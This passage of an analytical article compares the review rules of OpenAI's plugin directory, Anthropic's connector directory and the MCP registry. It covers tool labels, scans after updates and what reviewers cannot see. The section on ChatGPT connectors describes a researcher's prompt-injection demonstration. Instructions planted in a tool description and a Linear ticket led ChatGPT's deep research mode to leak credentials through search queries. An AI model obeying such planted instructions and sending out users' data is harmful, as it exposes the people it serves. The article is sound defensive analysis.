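|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's identity | Verifies the person or business, and requires proof of control over the server's web domain | Asks for company details and a contact, but no proof of domain ownership | Ties each server's name to the publisher's GitHub account or web domain |
| Privacy policy | Required, and must cover the data collected, its purposes, its recipients and how long the developer keeps it | Required, and must explain collection, use and retention | No rule in its moderation policy |
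| Limits on data | Only what the task needs. No passwords, keys, government identifiers, payment card data, protected health information or full chat histories | Only what the tool needs. No access to Claude's memory, chat history or users' files | No rule in its moderation policy |
| Tool labels | Each tool must declare whether it is read-only, whether it is destructive and whether it deals with the outside world | Each tool needs a title and a label as read-only or destructive | Not checked, since entries don't contain tool definitions |
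| After an update | Scans servers daily and holds back changed tool definitions until they pass | No resubmission when a server's tools change. New versions of plugins go through a scan | Leaves security scans to package registries and other marketplaces |

OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* prohibit much of what Wu and colleagues found in GPTs, including requests for passwords and keys. The advertising Action in the recipe GPT would break two rules, because plugins may not show ads or request the raw text of a conversation. Anthropic also bans advertising and sponsored content from its directory.

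To help OpenAI test a plugin, developers must also submit a test account with sample data, a video, five requests that the plugin should handle and three that it should refuse, according to OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*. OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* states only that the company "may perform automated scans or manual reviews", so it's unclear how much of this material a person reviews.

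Anthropic has two levels of review. It scans each connector automatically and, by default, lists it with a "Community" label. If Anthropic considers a connector especially useful, reviewers may test every tool and label the connector "Verified". But once a user connects a Community connector, its tools have the same access as any other connector's. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Connector verification* described Verified connectors as reviewed "for quality and security". By November, Anthropic said the label covered quality, compatibility and compliance with its policy, and that it "isn't a security audit". The more cautious wording doesn't show whether the review itself changed.

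Much of what Anthropic knows about a new connector comes from its developer. On the submission form, developers state whether the connector handles health data or sponsored content and make seven required acknowledgments, including one about collecting conversation data. Amazon used a similar form for Alexa apps. Phone app developers, who also report their own data practices, often fill in their privacy labels incorrectly.

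The Model Context Protocol registry's *Moderation Policy* tells users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation". The registry's operators remove malware, spam, illegal content and servers that don't work, but not servers with security flaws. They normally remove a server by marking its entry as deleted but leaving it readable, so marketplaces that have copied the entry must remove it themselves.

The registry's strongest check is on names. A publisher must log in through GitHub or prove control of a domain, and the server's name must begin with that account or domain. A stranger who copied Postmark's email server, as the developer of postmark-mcp did, could not publish it there under Postmark's domain. The check helps only people who read the full name, and it doesn't show whether the code is safe. The project relies partly on package registries such as npm, where postmark-mcp was available, to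 check the code.

### Tool labels and approvals

A tool's label can determine whether the user sees what the agent is about to send. In Claude, tools labelled read-only can run without confirmation for each call, while those labelled destructive always require it. Software can easily find missing labels, which Anthropic reports account for 30% of rejections. Wrong labels are harder to find because someone has to work out what the tool does.

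Even a correct read-only label doesn't show that the tool's operator receives the query, as the weather tool illustrated. OpenAI's third label, for contact with the outside world, doesn't necessarily show this either, because OpenAI's definition allows the label to be "false" for a tool that works only within a private account or a fixed catalogue, even if another company hosts the tool.

### What a reviewer can and cannot see

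Suppose a developer submits a tool that finds train tickets, with fields for two stations, a date and any special requirements. A reviewer can see these fields and would be right to object to an extra field for the traveller's date of birth "just in case". With the test account, the reviewer can search for a train from London to York and check that the tool returns only trains.

The reviewer can also compare the results with the privacy policy. OpenAI says plugins are commonly rejected for returning types of user data that their policy doesn't mention. This comparison is better than just checking that the link to the policy works, but it covers only the data the plugin returns. The test searches would look the same whether the ticket company deleted the record of each journey immediately or kept it and sold it to advertisers. Mobilewalla's handling of data from ad auctions it lost was invisible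 from outside for the same reason.

The company might also start selling the records a month after approval. OpenAI's daily scan would not detect this, because it would find the same four fields as before. OpenAI "retains the definition, not a copy of your server implementation", and developers can change their server's code or its results without a new scan as long as the published definition still fits.

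The scan does stop some changes. If the ticket company adds a field for the traveller's phone number, ChatGPT keeps using the old definition until the new one passes. This would also have blocked a trick like the one in Deadbugz, where a server replaced its harmless tool definitions after a few calls. But the ticket company could instead put a request for the phone number in its tool's results, much as the Alexa trip planner did, and the traveller's answer might fit in the field for special requirements. This would violate OpenAI's rule against collecting data the task doesn't need, but the daily comparison of definitions isn't designed to find it.

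Anthropic is less strict about changes to a connector. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Manage your listing after publishing* said there was "no scheduled re-review" and that Claude would pick up a server's new tools the next time it connected. Anthropic has since removed the statement about re-review, but developers still don't have to resubmit a server when they change its tools. A reviewer must approve changes to the tool names shown on the listing. The directory policy describes reviews as "initial and ongoing" without explaining what would prompt a later one. Anthropic monitors listed servers, and the figures it gives developers cover errors, speed and usage. Those figures probably wouldn't show that a server had begun selling its users' data.

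Anthropic can check more when it has the files. A plugin's skills and scripts are in a code repository, and the directory scans each new version before publishing it. If a version fails, users keep getting the previous one. This could stop an update like Urban VPN's if the scanner recognised the new code as harmful, but detectors tested on skills like those on ClawHub often missed harmful code. When a connector runs on a remote server, Anthropic has no files to scan. Outside researchers can't inspect the code either, whereas Koi could prove what Urban VPN collected because the code was on Koi's own computers.

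### Data passing between ChatGPT connectors

Users can add custom connectors to ChatGPT without a directory review. In 2025, OpenAI tried to make these connectors safer by restricting what they could do. For its deep research mode, in which it gathers information on its own for several minutes, ChatGPT accepted a custom connector only if it offered exactly two tools, search and fetch. Such a connector could not be used to delete a file or send an email.

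*How Deep Research Agents Can Leak Your Data*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, showed that data could still get out. The researcher connected ChatGPT to Linear, a service for tracking work, and to a custom server that recorded everything it received, then asked only for a table of open issues. ChatGPT put sensitive details from the Linear tickets into its searches on the custom server. One search combined information about a company system with login credentials from several tickets.

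The researcher had planted instructions to make a leak more likely, so the result doesn't show how often leaks would happen in ordinary use. ChatGPT has also changed since then. But the demonstration didn't need a forbidden tool, because a search query can itself carry data out.

Restricting connectors to search and fetch protected users' data from being changed or deleted. To prevent disclosure, OpenAI would also have had to restrict what the queries could contain. Users could see the queries in a side panel, but a research run often lasted more than ten minutes and nobody had to approve each search.

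Reviewing the two connectors separately might not have prevented the leak either, because Linear's connector has to return tickets and a search tool has to accept a query. The researcher planted instructions in a tool's description, which a reviewer could reject, but also in a ticket, which anyone who can write tickets could do long after a review.

### Rules without results

Cheng and colleagues could measure how often Alexa's certification caught violations because they knew which of their apps broke the rules. The companies' documents on their AI directories list requirements for developers but don't include how often reviewers catch violations. OpenAI and Anthropic both reserve the right to remove a listing at any time. Their rules give possible grounds, such as security concerns, but not the number of listings removed. The 30% figure for missing labels covers only rejected submissions,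 not connectors that passed review.

A strict rule that nobody enforces may prevent less leakage than a modest one that software checks every day. So although OpenAI's directory has more rules than Anthropic's, the table doesn't show that it leaks less data, or that either directory leaks less than the registry.

Outsiders could answer part of the question by collecting the tool definitions of listed plugins and counting the fields that the rules forbid, as Wu and colleagues did for Actions. The companies could go further. Anthropic records all the data sent in each tool call and the server's response, so it could count how often Claude sends a listed connector something the task didn't need. Searching those records would raise its own privacy problem, since they contain the personal details the search is meant to protect.
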